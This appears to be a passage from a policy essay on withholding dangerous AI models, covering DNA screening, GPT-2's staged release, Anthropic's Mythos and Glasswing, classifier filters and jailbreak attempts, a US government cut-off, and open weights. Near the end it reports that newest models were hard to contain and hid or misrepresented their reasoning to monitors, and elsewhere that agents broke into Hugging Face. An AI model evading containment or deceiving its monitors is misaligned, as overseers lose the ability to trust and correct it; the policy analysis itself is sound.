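Another proposal would put the duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked legislators to make these companies screen orders and keep records, Nextgov reports. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI might weaken this barrier. The 2025 order had already called for better screening. The resulting policy covers scientists with federal grants, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend it to everyone else using existing text.

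Screening happens late in the chain of misuse, where Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene, and it interferes very little with honest biologists. It is also convenient for AI companies, since somebody else does the screening. This convenience is a reason not to accept screening as a substitute for precautions on the models themselves, though it is not an objection to the proposal.

None of this applies to the university researcher with her training method, because software attacks don't require anyone to order DNA. A funder could adapt the biologists' procedure for AI, with a first assessment by the researcher, a check by a committee at her university and approval before the work begins. The committee would need people who understand computer security, and it would have to work quickly because a few months can make an AI result obsolete. The larger difficulty is that companies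 pay for much of the most capable AI research themselves, so a condition on public grants would restrain the university researcher but leave a company free to develop the same method.

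## How AI developers have withheld models, and who keeps the capability

A company that funds its own research mostly decides for itself what to withhold. In 2019, OpenAI held back a text generator based on little more than a forecast of misuse. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 after seeing the model find ways to break into widely used software.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word in text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam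 or abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and obstructing scientists who wanted to reproduce its results. Other critics noted that a state propaganda agency could afford to train its own version from the published paper, while most academics couldn't. A month later, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, which people who suspected a publicity stunt could cite as evidence.

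OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it let researchers at four institutions study the full model. In a Cornell University study, readers gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model, an argument from marginal risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but by the time of the full release OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

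The copies that other people made of GPT-2 suggest that it was never very dangerous, rather than that the delay kept it from people who would have misused it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and decided in June 2019, after talking to OpenAI and others, not to publish it. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, it took only one group that disagreed with withholding the model to release a copy, and no wave of misuse followed.

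Still, delaying the full release of GPT-2 did little harm, since researchers could work with the smaller versions and got the full one after nine months. A forecast can justify a temporary restriction even if it turns out to be wrong, but a permanent one would have needed much better evidence. There was little reason not to build GPT-2 at all, since nobody could have measured how convincing its articles were without it.

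### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of tests at Anthropic. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a working attack by the next morning. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with a focus on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The search that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost under $20,000.

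Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview against about a thousand open-source projects. The model took full control of ten fully updated programs, which neither of the two earlier models in the comparison had done even once. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack. A single flaw in a modern browser usually gets an intruder only as far as the next barrier.

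Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues say the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so Anthropic could have avoided them only by not making its models better programmers.

They expect such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help intruders, but defenders now depend on them. Attackers might still benefit first if developers release such models carelessly, so the argument for withholding Mythos Preview concerned a transitional period.

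### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to offer equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

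Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic couldn't describe them without helping intruders. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the contents from the hash, but once the document is published, anyone can check that it's the one Anthropic had in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This is a neat way to hold a developer to claims about something it is withholding, although readers have to take the claims on trust for several months.

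Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Work with the older Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes two releases earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and that more than 100 people contributed code.

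Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An intruder would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer, and Mozilla doesn't generally test whether each one is exploitable, so the repairs did not prevent 271 break-ins. Part of the credit also belongs to a system Mozilla built between the two releases to run models on its code and check what they reported. That system had already found serious flaws using models that anyone could buy.

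Mozilla also saw only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found. An early public release would therefore have made attacks faster and cheaper more than it would have enabled new kinds of attack. That distinction hardly matters for a gang that could never have hired an elite researcher, because it would still gain attacks it couldn't carry out before.

### Finding faster than anyone can repair

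Most software doesn't have a hundred people to repair it. In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. They had repaired 75, and Anthropic expected many more repairs because most of the reports were only a few weeks old. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design the repairs.

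In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked again after nearly five months. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, and its public ledger listed 202 as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. The model also seems to have overstated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about such flaws, but he took his figures from Anthropic's records. The total appears to cover only the open-source scan and to leave out whatever Microsoft or Apple repaired in their own code.

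The head start therefore helped Mozilla a great deal, but it helped a volunteer with a backlog much less. Even five months was far too short for open-source software. Holding the model back for longer would not have helped much unless somebody also paid for the repairs. Anthropic's budget of $100 million for using the model and $4 million for the open-source groups looks lopsided, though some of that use presumably went into writing repairs.

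### The charge that it was marketing

Computer security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security. He denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked to be trusted. Others accused Anthropic of overhyping its product, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* noted that both companies published warnings about AI in the same fortnight that they released their strongest models and filed to sell shares.

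Anthropic concedes part of Schneier's point, saying that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It bases its claim to a lead more on Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found Mythos Preview ahead at exploiting them.

A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone and would have had to ration the model anyway. Some US officials believed it had less computing power than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. But Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint".

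None of these motives would make the restriction wrong. Whether it was justified depends on whether the danger was real, and the evidence from Mozilla and AISI is a better guide to that than guesses about motives. Motive matters more for the next announcement, particularly if the developer won't let an outsider test the model.

### Fable 5 and a filter between the public and the model

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. On 9 June, it publicly released such a model, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to its Glasswing partners that day.

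The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It admitted setting the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model soon, and at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 runs without some of these classifiers.

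In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them. Outsiders who were offered a reward for bypassing them spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every such trick, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To help it do so, it keeps records of all traffic for 30 days, which business customers did not previously have to accept.

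Anthropic gave all its customers the capability but restricted part of it. This is much better for the public than refusing to sell the model, provided that users can't get around the restriction.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement after starting with a broader release. In April, Anthropic withheld the whole Mythos Preview model from the public and chose who could use it, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its later model Astra can also refuse more requests from users the company has flagged.

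Choosing partners by hand doesn't scale, and it favours organisations the developer already knows. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. Those that qualify have fewer requests blocked. A researcher unknown to Anthropic can at least apply, which she couldn't do when Glasswing began, but Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications.

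### What the developer keeps

When a developer withholds a model from the public, the developer and anyone it gives access to still have the capability. After 7 April, Anthropic and about 50 organisations could find flaws in nearly everyone's software, and everybody else had to hope that they would use this ability well. The Decoder reports that the organisations with access included the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so "defenders" is not a fully accurate description of the whole group.

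Some of what they learned reached outsiders. A hospital that had never heard of Glasswing got the Firefox repairs with its next update. But it couldn't use the model to check its own patient records system, which may be software that no partner uses. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's programs, which would be valuable to any thief or intelligence service. A developer that tests a model like this thoroughly can hardly avoid having such a list, but it then has a duty to guard the list and to get the flaws fixed as fast as maintainers can manage.

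Another advantage is that a developer can use a withheld model to build the next one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it described as noticeably better for many internal tasks and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, which is a normal part of research. Even so, a rival or regulator who sees only the released models will underestimate what the company can do.

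A filter can serve the company's business as well as public safety. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5's classifiers also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI and attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic has a safety reason for this, since a copy might lack safeguards. But when a company uses the same policy to stop customers from building weapons and competing models, someone outside the company needs to check that the policy isn't mostly meant to block competitors.

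### Washington decides who gets access

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed this, citing security. The worry had some basis, because Anthropic was then investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model. According to The Star, officials also feared that serving more companies would leave too little computing power for the government's own use. That second reason concerns the government's priority access to a scarce asset, not preventing misuse.

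Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The company had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it. The Pentagon then labeled the company a risk to its supply chain. People who fear private power may be alarmed that a company could refuse the Pentagon, while those who fear state power will be more alarmed by the Pentagon's response.

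The government's power became much plainer on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, when it ordered Anthropic under export control law to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

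| Date in 2026 | What the general public could use | Who could use the less restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Opus 4.6 | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Opus 4.8 | No customers |
| 26 June | Opus 4.8 | Some US organisations, with government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5, with a stricter filter | The same US organisations, with more to follow |

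The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, but Anthropic, which was under the order, ran the tests itself. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

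Anthropic said, reasonably, that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The episode gives some support both to people who want public authorities to set the limits and to people who fear that, because the government was able to stop a release within hours and did so without explaining why.

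Everyone outside the United States was in a worse position. All eleven launch partners were American. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic restored access to American organisations first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A German hospital that relied on either company for its security would have had no say in these decisions and could not have challenged them in a German court. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, now advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality, so the next cut-off may be more selective.

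### Open weights as a check on private power

People who worry about this concentration often favour open-weight models. Neither the US government nor the model's developer can switch off a model that runs on a hospital's own computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who asked for evidence of marginal risk, also credited open models with spreading the power to decide what a model may do. Hugging Face benefited from this when American models refused to help investigate its break-in and it used a Chinese model instead. Outsiders can also test an open model themselves, which would settle most arguments about whether a developer's claims about it are marketing.

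But open weights give an extortionist the same independence, and the developer can't take it back. They also spread power less widely than their supporters suggest. Few hospitals can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the strongest open models come from a handful of companies, mostly Chinese, that could stop publishing at any time.

Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, which limits how long a developer can keep a capability to itself. This is some check on private power, even if the leading developer publishes nothing. A developer could go further and publish its own weights once defenders had made their repairs, much as OpenAI published GPT-2 after a delay. This might work for a model that finds software flaws, though open-source repairs are slow, so the wait would probably be long. It would be reckless for a model that designs pathogens, because waiting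 would not make people immune.

The model could stay closed while someone other than the developer decides who gets access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could admit foreign hospitals and refuse intelligence agencies. It would need protection from both the US government and Anthropic, and nobody has yet explained where that protection would come from.

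### Models that staff think nobody should release

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that certain models could ever be safe to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the newest models were hard and perhaps impossible to contain in tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers disagreed about whether they could fix this. The sources are anonymous, and those critical of the companies had reason to talk, but their worry matches the companies' public statements. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

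According to Mills, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some saw narrower products for business, science or mathematics as a compromise.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents most misuse by strangers, but it concentrates power further because even the partners lose access. It also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI hadn't released. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

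Narrow products are more promising where the result is useful without the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof could be published without releasing the model. A security service might similarly send repairs to a program's maintainers without ever taking requests from the public. But staff would still be running the powerful model to produce these results, with whatever danger that involves.

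Only the proposal to stop training would mean not building a model. A developer could also try to build a model without a particular skill. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still sends requests flagged as cybersecurity risks to a weaker model, so it evidently didn't count on this to remove the skill.

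A duty not to build a model does little more to prevent misuse by strangers than a duty to withhold it. Mozilla could repair its 271 flaws because Anthropic had built Mythos Preview and kept it from intruders. Refusing to build it would have prevented those repairs, and rivals were only weeks behind. A duty not to build has to rest on dangers that remain when the developer withholds the model, such as theft, abuse by the company or its government, and the makers' inability to control the model. GPT-2 posed none of these dangers to a serious degree. Mythos Preview posed real dangers of theft and abuse, but they were probably smaller than the benefit to defenders. If the staff are right about the newest models, the danger that their makers can't control them is now large enough that refusing to sell them would leave most of the danger in place.

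The spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when doing so costs it money, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security first. A promise like this would be worth more if the company named, before training began, the test results that would make it stop. Developers' existing rules are easy to change. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it slowed Astra under that framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had a fair reason, since most of the document dated from 2023 and dealt with dangers that were then hypothetical. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that can revise it while a model is approaching it.
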